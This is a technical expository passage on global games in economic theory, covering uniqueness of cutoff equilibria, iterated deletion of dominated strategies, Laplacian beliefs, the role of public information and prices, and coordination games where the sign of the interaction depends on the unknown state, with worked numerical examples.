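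In this equilibrium a player with a signal of −2.5 invests and a player with a signal of 2.5 does not, although the project is worth more to the second player. She stays out because she expects the other player to have a signal of around 1.25, at which this strategy also calls for staying out. So a cutoff is the best reply to a cutoff, but not to every strategy. The proof fails here at the step about the others' actions, because good news still means that the other player's signal is probably higher, but a higher signal no longer means that he is more likely to invest.

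The strategy also lies between the two extremes, as Vives and Van Zandt's theorem requires. Players invest on some signals above −5.28 and on all signals above 5.28.

This game has private values, but the example also works with common values. If the project is instead worth θ to both players, a player with signal x expects it to be worth x/2. Halving b and h then halves the gain at every signal, so the same three switches are an equilibrium with b of about 5.45 and a safe payoff of about −2.72.

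The example shows that such equilibria are possible, not that they are likely to matter in practice. A signal has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so signals below −5 or above 5 occur only about four times in 10,000. Players following this strategy therefore almost always invest when their signal is negative and stay out when it is positive, and it is hard to imagine real investors arriving at such a convention. Players invest almost always in the largest equilibrium and almost never in the smallest.

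### When types differ enough

Equilibria like this one disappear if a player's own type matters enough compared with what she learns from it about the others. *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information* (Mason and Valentinyi, 2003) shows this for a large population in which a player's gain is her own type plus a term that depends on how many others act. Types are normal with standard deviation v, and any two have correlation ρ.

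If ρ = 0, a player learns nothing about the others from her type. The term for the others' actions is then the same at every type, so her gain rises one for one with her type whatever strategies the others use, even the rule with three switches. Every best reply is therefore a cutoff, and every equilibrium is a cutoff equilibrium.

If ρ is positive, a higher type also changes what she expects the others to do, and this can work against the direct effect. Mason and Valentinyi find that the direct effect always wins if

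√(1 − ρ²)/ρ > |b|/(√(2π)·v),

where |b| is the size of the interaction term without its sign. For there to be only one cutoff equilibrium, it is enough that

√((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) > |b|/(√(2π)·v).

When both conditions hold, the game has a single equilibrium, and it is a cutoff equilibrium. In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's game, ρ is 0.5 and v is about 1.41. The left side of each condition is then about 1.73, so both conditions hold if b is below about 6.1. But b is 10.90, so the conditions do not rule out the equilibrium with three switches.

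Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, extend the argument to many other games. Suppose that a player's gain rises by at least 2 for every unit increase in her type, and that moving her opponent's cutoff by one unit changes her gain by at most 1. Then a one-unit change in his cutoff moves hers by at most half a unit. Any two different pairs of cutoffs therefore move closer together when both players best-respond, so only one pair can be an equilibrium. The argument holds whenever the first number is larger than the second.

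Unlike the standard proofs that a global game has only one equilibrium, this result needs neither complements nor dominance regions. However, it requires that players not learn too much about each other from their own types. When signals are very precise, ρ is close to 1 and the first condition fails, although the investment game with a flat prior still has only one equilibrium. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, and they are least useful for the small-noise games that economists have studied most.

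### When players hear about each other's signals

So far, each player has had one signal, and a higher estimate of θ has always gone with a higher estimate of what the others will do. This can fail when players have other information. In *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing*, Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues (2015) let each player receive a noisy report of every other player's signal before choosing. In a bank run, for example, depositors may talk to each other about the bank. Mahdavifar and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which each player combines all this information into a single estimate of θ and compares it with a cutoff.

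The investment game with two players and a flat prior shows why. Suppose the noise in the signals and the additional noise in the reports each have a standard deviation of 0.5. A player's best estimate of θ is then two thirds of her own signal plus one third of the report. Suppose also that the other player acts when his estimate is above 0.5. The following three players all have an estimate of 0.5.

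| Own signal | Report of the other's signal | Probability that the other acts | Gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The report matters more for predicting the other player's action than for estimating θ, because the other player relies mainly on the signal that the report describes. A player with a good signal and a bad report can therefore have the same estimate of θ as a player with a middling signal and a middling report, but be more pessimistic about the other player joining. When the second player is indifferent, the first wants to stay out, so no single cutoff in the estimate is right for both.

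Changing the cutoff to another value, t, doesn't help. Some combinations of signal and report give an estimate just below t but make the other player almost certain to act. The gain from acting is then nearly t, so staying out, as the rule requires, is optimal only if t is not positive. Other combinations give an estimate just above t but make the other player almost certain to stay out. The gain from acting is then nearly t − b, so acting, as the rule requires, is optimal only if t is at least b. No t satisfies both conditions when b is positive.

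Players can still follow a more general threshold rule and act if some increasing function of the signal and the reports is above zero. Mahdavifar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists if there is enough noise, and they conjecture that it fails to exist at some noise levels. (In their model, θ is the strength of a regime, so players act on low signals.)

The step-by-step construction of the largest equilibrium suggests that the conjecture is wrong. If players always act, the best reply is to act when the estimate of θ is positive, and this rule increases in both the signal and the report. A higher signal or report also suggests that the other player has more favorable information, so the best reply to an increasing rule is also increasing. Players act less often at each step, but they never stop acting altogether, because a player whose estimate is above b always acts.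 The sequence therefore converges to an increasing rule that is a best reply to itself, whatever the amount of noise. Noise can still affect whether this is the only equilibrium.

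## When is there only one cutoff equilibrium, and does a common value matter?

With a flat prior, the indifference condition of the running example has only one solution, k = b/2, for every positive b and every amount of noise. Players can reach the same cutoff without assuming that the others are in equilibrium if they all avoid strategies that are certain to be bad, know that the others do so too, know that the others know it, and so on.

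### Deleting strategies from both ends

An action is dominated at a signal if the other action has a higher expected payoff whatever the other players do. Iterated deletion removes all strategies that use dominated actions, then repeats this with the strategies that remain, because removing some strategies can make more actions dominated. If a single strategy remains, the game is dominance solvable. Morris and Shin apply iterated deletion to the investment game, where b = 1. The numbers below are for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a flat prior.

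In the first round, only the dominance regions matter. A player with a signal below 0 stays out, and a player with a signal above 1 invests.

In the second round, each player knows that nobody invests on a signal below 0. The most optimistic belief she can still hold is that the other player invests on every signal above 0. If her own signal is 0.148, she expects θ to be 0.148 and thinks the other's signal is below 0 with probability 0.148, so she would just break even by investing. She stays out with any lower signal. Similarly, the most pessimistic belief is that the other player invests only on signals above 1, and a player with a signal above 0.852 invests even then.

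| Round | Stay out below | Invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 6 | 0.399 | 0.601 |

Each later round cuts the remaining distance to 0.5 by about 26 percent. After 20 rounds, only signals within 0.002 of 0.5 remain undecided. The two ends of the undecided range must meet there because each converges to a cutoff that is a best reply to itself, and 0.5 is the only such cutoff. In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's game with three switches, the same procedure stopped at −5.28 and 5.28 because both cutoffs were best replies to themselves.

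The deletion doesn't assume that players use cutoffs. It rules out every other strategy, including rules with several switches.

Less noise makes the process slower. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes fourteen rounds to bring both ends within 0.01 of one half. With 0.01, it takes more than a hundred. With no noise at all, the process stops after the first round, and both actions survive whenever θ is between 0 and 1. This is why the limit of small noise differs sharply from the game without noise. A player with a signal of 0.4 and noise of 0.01 is almost certain that θ is not near 0, but her best action still depends on players with signals near 0, through a long chain of players who each worry about someone with a slightly worse signal.

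Investors probably don't go through a hundred rounds of this reasoning. Morris and Shin argue that investors don't need to, because a much simpler procedure leads to the same choices.

### The uniform belief at the cutoff

Suppose that there are very many players and that all of them use the cutoff k. A player whose signal is exactly k wonders what share of the others will act. The share is at most z if θ is at or below a certain value, which we find by solving 1 − Φ((k − θ)/σ) = z for θ:

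θ = k − σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − z).

With a flat prior, a player whose signal equals the cutoff k believes that θ is normal with mean k and standard deviation σ. At most a share z of the others act when θ is at or below k − σΦ⁻¹(1 − z), and she thinks this has probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − z)) = z. For example, she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that at most 10 percent of the others act. Her belief about the share is therefore uniform between 0 and 1 and does not depend on σ.

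This is because she learns a lot about θ from her signal but nothing about whether her error was high or low compared with other people's, so she could be anywhere in the ranking of signals.

Morris and Shin call this belief Laplacian, after Laplace's advice to treat unknown events as equally likely. A player can estimate θ from her signal, suppose that every share of participants is equally likely, and choose the better action. In the investment game, she invests if her signal is above 0.5. Away from the cutoff, the uniform belief is wrong but still leads to the right choice. For example, a player with a signal of 0.6 and noise of 0.1 should expect another player to invest with probability 0.76, so her expected gain is 0.36. The uniform belief would give her an expected gain of 0.1, but she invests either way.

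The result holds for a large class of games. If the gain from acting increases with both θ and the share of others who act, and there are dominance regions at both ends, the cutoff under a flat prior is the θ at which the average gain over all shares from 0 to 1 is zero. Morris and Shin prove this for private values and for any noise distribution, even an asymmetric one.

In a game with two players and two actions, the Laplacian action is also the risk-dominant action, an earlier idea of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. When both players face the same payoffs, an action is risk dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. Investing is risk dominant if θ is above 0.5. In van Damme and Carlsson's bet, where θ is 0.1, declining is risk dominant. Global games therefore give a reason to select the risk-dominant equilibrium even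 when the other equilibrium is better for everyone.

### What an informative prior changes

Common and private values lead to the same cutoff when the prior is flat, because a player's estimate of θ is then equal to her signal, but the cutoffs differ when the prior is informative.

For a common value, write m for the posterior mean of θ of a player whose signal equals the cutoff. The formula for the posterior mean gives

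k − m = τ0(m − y)/τ.

The indifference condition then becomes

m = b·Φ(g(m − y)), where g = τ0/(τs),

and s is again the standard deviation of another player's signal as she sees it, with

s² = 1/(τ0 + τ) + 1/τ = (τ0 + 2τ)/(τ(τ0 + τ)).

Since m is linear and increasing in k, each solution for m gives exactly one cutoff. The left side of the condition has slope 1. The right side is steepest at m = y, where its slope is b·g/√(2π), because the normal density is at most 1/√(2π). If this slope is at most 1, the two sides can meet only once.

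If the slope is above 1, some prior mean produces several cutoffs. When y = b/2, one solution is m = b/2. The right side is steeper than the left there, so it is higher just above b/2. But the right side never exceeds b, so the two sides are equal again at some larger m, which gives another solution. By symmetry, there is also a solution below b/2.

There is therefore a single cutoff for every prior mean exactly when b·g is at most √(2π). Squaring this and inserting s gives the bound for a common value:

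b² ≤ 2πτ(τ0 + 2τ) / (τ0²(τ0 + τ)).

With private values, the player at the cutoff gets k itself from the project, so the condition is k = b·Φ((k − m)/s). The same steps give

b² ≤ 2π(τ0 + τ)(τ0 + 2τ) / (τ·τ0²).

Morris and Shin give both bounds in their 2005 notes. Other bounds apply when b is negative. Mason and Valentinyi's condition for a single cutoff equilibrium becomes the private-value bound when rewritten in terms of τ0 and τ, although they derived it for a different purpose.

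The largest b for which the cutoff equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique is smaller with a common value than with private values, by a factor of τ/(τ0 + τ). If everybody's cutoff rises by one unit, the belief of a player at the cutoff about whether another player stays out changes by the same amount in both games. With private values, the project is worth one unit more to her at the new cutoff. With a common value, she expects it to be worth only τ/(τ0 + τ) more, because she attributes part of the better signal to noise. The higher cutoff is self-sustaining if the greater chance of others staying out lowers her expected payoff by as much as the project's higher expected value raises it. That value rises by less with a common value, so a smaller b is enough for more than one cutoff equilibrium.

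### One game with three cutoffs

Let b = 1, y = 0.5, τ0 = 4 and τ = 1. The prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise a standard deviation of 1, so a player gives her own signal a weight of one fifth. The bound on b is about 3.43 with private values and about 0.69 with a common value. With b = 1, there should therefore be one cutoff equilibrium with private values and, because y = b/2, several with a common value.

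The table checks this. Each row supposes that everybody uses the cutoff k and gives the position of a player whose signal equals it.

| Cutoff k | Expected θ | Probability that another stays out | Gain, common value | Gain, private value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −1.80 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| 2.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.80 |

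With private values, the gain is zero only at a cutoff of 0.5. With a common value, it is zero at three cutoffs, and each is a best reply to itself because actions are complements.

In the equilibrium with the cutoff of 2.75, a player who sees 2.7 stays out. She expects θ to be only about 0.94, because the prior makes a value as high as 2.7 very unlikely. She concludes that her signal was mostly noise and that the other player has probably seen something much lower. He invests only if his signal is above 2.75, so she is almost certain that he will stay out. In the equilibrium with the cutoff of −1.75, the same player is almost certain that he will invest.

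In these equilibria, the probability that a given player invests, before the signals arrive, is about 2 percent with the highest cutoff, 50 percent with the middle one and 98 percent with the lowest. Iterated deletion helps little here. After the first round, players stay out below −2 and invest above 3, and all later rounds together only narrow the range in between to −1.75 through 2.75.

When the bound is violated, several cutoffs exist for some values of the prior mean y, but not all. In this example, there are three cutoffs only if y lies between about 0.43 and 0.57. If y is 0.6, there is a single cutoff at about −2.3, and people almost always invest.

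### Noise that matters and noise that doesn't

More precise signals restore a single cutoff. With b = 1 and τ0 = 4, reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.72 is enough. The next table gives the largest b that guarantees one cutoff at every prior mean, again for τ0 = 4.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Largest b, common value | Largest b, private value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 5.48 |
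| 1 | 0.69 | 3.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 3.07 |
| 0.1 | 8.78 | 9.13 |

The two columns nearly agree when the noise is small but are very different when it is large. With a common value, noise only makes signals less informative. When signals are almost uninformative, all players hold nearly the same belief about θ, and the game is close to the one in which θ is public, where coordinating on either action can be an equilibrium. With private values, the "noise" is a real difference between players. When σ is large, the project suits many of them so well or so badly that they have a dominant action, and this determines what the rest should do.

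The two games also differ when the prior is very precise. As τ0 grows without limit, the common-value bound shrinks to zero, so even a tiny positive b leads to several equilibria for some prior mean once τ0 is large enough. The private-value bound instead approaches √(2π)·σ, about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise.

When the noise is small, as in most of the literature, the common value hardly matters. Morris and Shin prove that, for any smooth prior that gives weight to every value of θ, the strategies that survive deletion converge to the flat-prior cutoff as σ falls to zero, even when payoffs depend on θ. In the earlier example with y = 1 and τ0 = 1, the common-value and private-value cutoffs are 0.27 and 0.43 when the noise is 0.5, and 0.48 and 0.49 when it is 0.1.

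How small the noise must be depends on the prior. When signals are much more precise than the prior, both bounds are close to b² ≤ 4πτ/τ0². The precision of private signals must therefore increase at least in proportion to the square of the precision of public information. If new public information doubles τ0, private signals must become about four times as precise to still guarantee uniqueness. The most influential criticism of global games starts from this requirement.

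### Prices as public signals

The bounds treat the prior as given, but in a currency crisis much public information comes from markets, where people trade on their private signals. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, add such a market to a model of attacks on a regime, such as a fixed exchange rate. Each agent pays a cost c to attack and receives 1 if the regime falls, which happens if the share of attackers is larger than θ, the regime's strength. Agents therefore attack on low signals. They have a flat prior, a private signal with noise σx and a public signal with noise σz, which plays the part of the informative prior. Angeletos and Werning find one equilibrium in cutoff strategies for every value of the public signal exactly when

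σx ≤ √(2π)·σz².

If σz is fixed, the equilibrium is unique when private signals are precise enough. As σx goes to zero, the regime falls exactly when θ is below 1 − c. The uniform belief gives the same threshold, because under it the probability of a large enough attack is 1 − θ, which exceeds c exactly when θ is below 1 − c.

Now suppose that, before deciding whether to attack, the agents trade an asset that pays θ. Agents with better signals trade more aggressively on them, so the price reflects θ more closely. It can't reveal θ completely, because the supply of the asset is random. In equilibrium the price acts as a public signal with noise

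σp = (risk aversion) × (noise in supply) × σx².

If private noise halves, the noise in the price falls to a quarter of its previous level. Suppose risk aversion and supply noise are both 1. With σx = 0.8, the price has noise of 0.64 and the equilibrium is unique. With σx = 0.4, the price has noise of 0.16, the condition for uniqueness fails, and there are several equilibria. If the public signal had kept its noise of 0.64, the equilibrium would still have been unique. Better private information therefore destroys uniqueness in this model. As the noise vanishes, there is one equilibrium in which the regime always survives in the critical range of θ and another in which it always falls.

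The result also holds without a financial market. Angeletos and Werning obtain several equilibria with small noise when agents see a noisy public signal of how many others are attacking, as depositors might when television shows a queue outside a bank. But the precision of public information has to grow faster than the square root of the precision of private signals. Angeletos and Werning also study an asset whose payoff is only imperfectly related to θ. If this additional noise doesn't vanish, the price remains imprecise, and small private noise leads to a unique equilibrium again.

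In Tsyvinski, Mukherji and Hellwig's *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises* (2006), the market sets the interest rate, which affects both how traders divide their money and whether the currency is devalued. They find that the model has several equilibria and that private signals change this only in special cases. They conclude that the uniqueness results of global games do not apply to market-based models of currency crises. Tarashev's *Currency Crises and the Informational Role of Interest Rates* (2003) also studies a model in which interest rates carry information, but looks for conditions under which the equilibrium is unique.

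I find this objection convincing for markets with an informative price, but much weaker for protests or bank deposits, where nothing comparable combines everyone's information before people choose. In each case, the outcome depends on how much people can learn from public sources.

### Other small doubts, other predictions

Global games replace common knowledge of θ with a small doubt. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2007 that different small doubts can lead to different predictions.

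Suppose that θ is 0.4 in the investment game. The global game with a flat prior and tiny noise predicts that both players stay out, because 0.4 is below one half. Suppose instead that each player is sure that θ is 0.4, is sure that the other is sure of it, and so on for a thousand steps, but that the last belief in the chain is that θ is 2. The imagined player who holds that last belief would invest whatever the other does. A player who is sure that θ is 0.4 and that she faces this imagined player expects a gain of 0.4 from investing, so she invests too. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the two real players, so investing is their only reasonable choice. If the last belief is that θ is −1, their only reasonable choice is to stay out.

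In practice nobody could distinguish either chain of beliefs from common knowledge that θ is 0.4. So the unique prediction of a global game comes from the particular kind of doubt it assumes, and anyone who uses the prediction has to defend that assumption.

Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, take up this criticism and the one about prices. They add another, which they attribute to Christopher Sims, Lars Svensson, Michael Woodford and others, that it makes little sense to argue about whether the noisy signals are more precise than public information if we don't know what those signals correspond to in real life.

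### Rank beliefs

Morris and Shin's reply is that noisy signals are only one way of producing the beliefs that matter. What drives the result is how each player thinks she ranks among the others. Let R(x) be the probability that a player with signal x assigns to another player having a lower signal. The condition for a cutoff equilibrium can then be written as

m(k) = b·R(k),

or k = b·R(k) with private values. With a flat prior, R is one half at every signal, so the right side is constant and there is only one cutoff. With a normal prior, R rises with the signal. In the example with three cutoffs, it is 0.05 at −1.75 and 0.95 at 2.75, and it rises fast enough between them to match the expected value of θ three times.

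Rank beliefs need not rise with the signal. Morris and Shin compare a player to a student who knows her own exam score but not her classmates'. She may take a high score as a sign that she did better than most, or she may conclude that the exam was easy and that others did better still. In the second case, her rank belief falls as her score rises. Morris and Shin prove that the outcome is unique if rank beliefs stay constant or fall as the signal rises, however precise private and public information are.

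The simplest case is a project that costs p and pays 1 if at least a share q of the players invest. Players who think every rank equally likely believe the project succeeds with probability 1 − q, so they invest if p + q is below 1. If the project needs 60 percent participation, they invest at a cost of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

In the published version, *Common belief foundations of global games* (2016), Morris, Shin and Yildiz prove more generally that players have only one reasonable action if they are nearly certain of each other's rank beliefs, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on. They argue that this explains the selection results for global games. The condition fails in the chain that ended with a belief in θ = 2, because the last player who believes that θ is 0.4 is sure that the other's estimate is higher than hers.

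The reply makes the assumption much clearer but does not show that it is true. An economist who uses a global game to predict a bank run must now assume that depositors have no idea whether they are more or less worried than the average depositor. That assumption will be reasonable in some situations and not others, and it may be easier to judge than the precision of depositors' signals.

Morris and Yildiz (2016), in *Crises*, identify one such situation. Each player's private value combines a common shock with an individual one. The common shock has fat tails, so very large common shocks are much more likely than very large individual ones. A player whose combined shock is very large concludes that nearly all of it was common. She then learns almost nothing about her own rank, so R returns towards one half. With normal shocks, R would instead go to 0 or 1.

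After a large shock, the risk-dominant action is the only reasonable one, but after a small shock both actions may be reasonable. For example, if the return on investing has been close to 0.4 all along, people may keep investing because they expect others to. If it has just crashed to 0.4 from a much higher level, everybody stops. Morris and Yildiz use this to explain why the same fundamentals lead to a crisis at some times and not at others. Their explanation doesn't require a unique equilibrium everywhere, and it seems to me a more believable use of the theory than the claim that noise always removes multiplicity.

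The uniform belief can also arise in other ways. In Morris and Yang's *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, players pay a small cost to learn about θ and decide what to learn. If no amount of money lets them perfectly distinguish two nearly identical states, there is a unique equilibrium as the cost becomes small, and players again act as if every share of participants were equally likely. The noise then represents the limit of what people can find out.

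There are other candidates besides the uniform belief. Frankel (2024) compares seven theories of how people settle on one equilibrium, including two based on rules of thumb and three from evolutionary game theory. All seven predict that a person chooses the best reply to some imagined distribution of how many others take part, so the theories can differ on which distribution that is.

### Signals of unknown quality

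So far, players have known exactly how noisy their signals are. Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, assumes that they know only a range for the precision of their signals and judge each action by its worst case in that range.

His opening example has a project that pays 2 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. It succeeds if the state is good and more than two thirds of the players invest. The state is good with probability one half. Each player sees a signal, G or B, that is right with probability p. If everybody knows that p is one half, the signals are uninformative. It is then an equilibrium for everybody to invest, with an expected gain of 0.5 each, and also for nobody to invest.

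Now suppose that players know only that p is between 1/2 and 1. For a player who sees B, the worst case is a perfectly accurate signal (p = 1), because the state is then certainly bad, so she stays out. For a player who sees G, the worst case is an uninformative signal (p = 1/2), because half of the others have then seen B and are staying out, which leaves too few investors. She stays out as well, so the only equilibrium is one in which nobody invests.

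The same happens in the running example with b = 1. Suppose y is 0.45 and the signals may be nearly uninformative. A player at any moderate cutoff can then think it possible that θ is about 0.45 and that the other player has about a one-half chance of staying out, which would give her a loss of about 0.05. Low cutoffs therefore cannot be equilibria, and if the range of possible precisions is wide enough, only one equilibrium cutoff remains. If the precision were known to be low, there would be several.

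If y is above one half and the cutoff is unique, players who know their signals are of low quality rely on the favorable prior and invest more, while players who are unsure of the quality invest less, because staying out has a certain payoff. Ui concludes that news of uncertain quality makes a currency attack less likely, because not attacking is the safe action, but makes a debt crisis more likely, because a lender's safe action is to refuse to renew the loan.

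### More than two actions

A firm may choose among several levels of investment instead of just investing or not. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that small noise still leads to a unique outcome with any number of players and actions. But that outcome may depend on the distribution of the noise, unlike in the investment game. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi point out the same dependence and characterize the possible selections when many players each have two actions. A unique equilibrium is of limited use for prediction if it changes with the distribution of errors that nobody can observe.

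Frankel, Morris and Pauzner assume that a single state θ moves all payoffs in the same direction. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, instead lets two players observe a noisy version of the whole payoff table. Uniqueness can then fail because of better response cycles, in which the players take turns switching to an action that is better for them, given what the other is doing, and eventually return to where they started. According to Golden (2026), in *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, Veiel proves that, for a broad class of games with complements, small noise selects a unique equilibrium exactly when certain sets of actions contain no cycle of a risk-dominant kind. Deletion from the two ends works because a choice at one signal forces a choice at the next. Around a cycle, this forcing can continue forever without settling the players' choices.

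Golden proves that in a two-player game of complements a cycle requires at least six switches and at least three actions for each player, so the investment game, with only two actions, can't have a cycle. He constructs a three-action game that does. He also shows that cycles are impossible, for any number of actions, if each player's payoff is the product of a number that depends on her own action and a number that depends on the other player's. The investment game at θ = 0.4 has this form. Investing counts as 1 and staying out as 0, and the multiplier is 0.4 if the other player invests and −0.6 if not. The other player's choice can then change the size of the payoff differences between a player's actions, or reverse the ranking of all the actions, but it can't reorder them in any other way. Payoffs close enough to this form also rule out cycles. Golden relies on Veiel's theorem to get from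 the absence of cycles to a unique equilibrium.

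## What if the sign of the interaction depends on the unknown common value?

In the running example, b is a fixed number, and a player who acts receives θ even if she acts alone. But many joint projects, such as the two officers' coup that Shadmehr and Bernhardt study, yield a benefit only if others join in. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Other acts | Other does not act |
|---|---|---|
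| **Act** | θ | l |
| **Do not act** | w | h |

If the other player acts, the gain from acting is θ − w. If he does not, it is l − h, which is negative because h is larger than l. Write μ = h − l for the cost of acting alone. With A equal to 1 if the other player acts and 0 if not,

gain from acting = −μ + (θ − w + μ)A.

The interaction term is now θ − w + μ, so its sign depends on the unknown state. Actions are complements when θ is above w − μ and substitutes when it is below. If w = 0 and μ = 0.2, for example, the sign changes at θ = −0.2.

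If the players knew θ, the range of θ where actions are substitutes would not matter. When θ is below w, staying out is dominant, so nobody acts. When θ is above w, both acting and both staying out are equilibria. But players with private signals sometimes act when θ is very low, and they know this can happen.

Besides coups, Shadmehr and Bernhardt apply the game to firms choosing whether to move to a new platform, countries choosing whether to give up tariffs, and people who would have to leave their partners to start a relationship with each other. The payoff w can be above or below h. For example, a ruler may reward the officer who stayed loyal during a failed coup, or may put the whole army under closer surveillance. Most work on coordination rules out a change of sign. Basak and colleagues, for instance, assume that the interaction term in their common-value games is never negative.

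### Learning about θ from the other player's action

The gain now contains the product of θ and A, so a player must consider how the two are correlated. As before, her expected gain is P(E − w) − (1 − P)μ, where P is the probability that the other player acts and E is the expected value of θ given that he does.

A player can't see what the other player does before she chooses. But she receives θ only if he acts too, so she cares how good θ is likely to be when he acts. If he acts only on good signals, his acting is good news about θ.

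The numerical examples in this section use a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and noise with standard deviation 1, unless noted. A player who sees x then expects θ to be x/2. Suppose that w = 0 and acting alone costs nothing (μ = 0). In the cutoff equilibrium, players act on signals above −0.54. A player at the cutoff expects θ to be −0.27, which is worse than staying out, yet she is willing to act. If the other player stays out, she loses nothing, and if he acts, his signal must have been above −0.54, which raises her estimate of θ to 0. If she acts, whether the project goes ahead depends on his information. *When Can Citizen Communication Hinder Successful Revolution?* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt) calls this a "learning-in-equilibrium" incentive.

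The same inference can also discourage acting. If the other player lowers his cutoff, he acts at lower signals. A player who acts is then less likely to be alone, which makes acting more attractive to her. But his acting is also weaker evidence that θ is high, which makes acting less attractive to her. The table shows both effects for a player who sees a signal of 0, with w = 0 and μ = 0.2.

| Other's cutoff | Probability that he acts | Expected θ if he acts | Her gain from acting |
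|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| −2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| he always acts | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Her gain first rises and then falls as the other player acts on lower signals. When he starts acting on one more signal, her gain changes in proportion to the interaction term she would expect if she knew both signals. Her estimate of θ from two signals is their sum divided by 3. The actions are complements when this estimate is above −0.2, which happens when her own signal is 0 and his is above −0.6. With a signal of 0, she therefore wants him to act on all signals down to −0.6 and on none below it.

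Her best reply moves in the same way. If his cutoff falls from 1 to −0.26, her best-reply cutoff falls from 0.23 to −0.26. If he then always acts, her best-reply cutoff rises to 0. In a game of complements, it could not have risen. Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2011), in *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs*, list this among the ways uncertain payoffs contradict conventional wisdom about protest, since a citizen who is too willing to revolt makes others less willing.

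The earlier single-crossing argument still implies that the best reply to a cutoff is always a cutoff, but the gain need not rise at every signal. With the same w and μ, if the other player uses a cutoff of 0, the gain is about −0.20 at extremely low signals, where the other player almost certainly stays out. It falls to −0.27 at a signal of −3 and then rises to 0.06 at a signal of 0.

### None, one or two cutoffs

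We can count the symmetric cutoff equilibria by tracking the gain of a player whose signal equals the common cutoff k as k rises from very low to very high values.

When k is very low, both players almost always act, and a player at the cutoff expects θ to be very low, so her gain from acting is far below zero. As k rises, she expects a higher θ, which increases her gain. But the other player also becomes less likely to act, because a player with an unusually high signal expects the other's signal to be lower. With normal noise, this second effect eventually dominates. The chance that the other player has an even higher signal is 2 percent at k = 5 and about 0.002 percent at k = 10. This chance shrinks much faster than the benefit of acting together grows, so the gain falls back towards −μ.

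The gain therefore starts and ends below zero, with a single peak in between. There are two finite cutoffs if the peak is above zero, one if it touches zero, and none if it is below zero. Since a higher μ lowers the gain at every k, cutoff equilibria exist only when μ is at most some critical value μ*. Players can't make up for a high loss from acting alone by being choosier, because this makes them more likely to be alone.

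With w = 0, μ* is about 0.49.

| μ | Lower cutoff | Chance that a player acts | Higher cutoff | Chance that a player acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.26 | 57% | 3.57 | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 44% | 2.07 | 7% |
| 0.48 | 0.75 | 30% | 1.25 | 19% |
| 0.49 | none | 0% | none | 0% |

The critical value μ* depends heavily on w. It is about 1.4 when w = −1 and about 4,800 when w = −5. At w = −5, almost any signal makes θ look better than w, so players nearly always act and therefore rarely act alone.

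Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2011) established the pattern of two or none for normal noise, but it does not hold for every kind of noise. They later worked out a case in which θ and the noise both follow the logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has fatter tails. A player with a signal of 10 then still believes there is a 6 percent chance that the other player's signal is higher. As k rises, this chance shrinks about as fast as the prize grows, so their product approaches one half and the gain approaches ½ − μ.

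If μ is below one half, the gain is still positive at the highest cutoffs and crosses zero only once, from below. In the paper's example with w = −1.5, there is one finite cutoff when μ = 0.1, two when μ = 1, and none when μ exceeds about 2.14. The difference between one cutoff and two depends on beliefs at extreme signals, which almost never occur under either distribution, so I would not attach much importance to the exact number.

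The lower cutoff is easier to relate to the earlier results. With normal noise that shrinks to zero, a player at this cutoff thinks the other player is equally likely to act or not, and learns nothing important from the other player's action. The indifference condition becomes (k − w)/2 = μ/2, so the cutoff approaches w + μ, the value of θ at which acting becomes risk dominant, while the higher cutoff goes to infinity.

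### Why nobody acting is always an equilibrium

Nobody acting is also an equilibrium at any level of noise, even when there is only one finite cutoff, as the coup example showed. The game has only one dominance region, at low θ, so iterated deletion can start only from low signals. It rules out acting at some very low signals but never rules out staying out, however good the signal.

Giorgini's *Regime Change and Equilibrium Multiplicity* (2021) presents Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's 2014 paper of the same name, which examines when models of mass uprisings have one or two dominance regions. Many citizens decide whether to take part in an uprising at a cost. If the share who take part reaches a threshold T, the regime falls and the participants receive θ.

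Suppose first that citizens know T but not θ. Staying home is dominant if θ is below the cost, but taking part is never dominant. With normal noise there are again either two finite cutoffs or none, and zero participation is always an equilibrium.

Now suppose that citizens know θ, which is above the cost, but not T. If they think T could be negative, there are states in which the regime falls even if nobody protests, and taking part is then dominant. This gives a second dominance region and removes the equilibrium with no participation. The equilibrium is unique if the noise in the signals has a standard deviation below √(2π) times the prior variance of T. Angeletos and Werning's condition for uniqueness has the same form, with a public signal in place of the prior.

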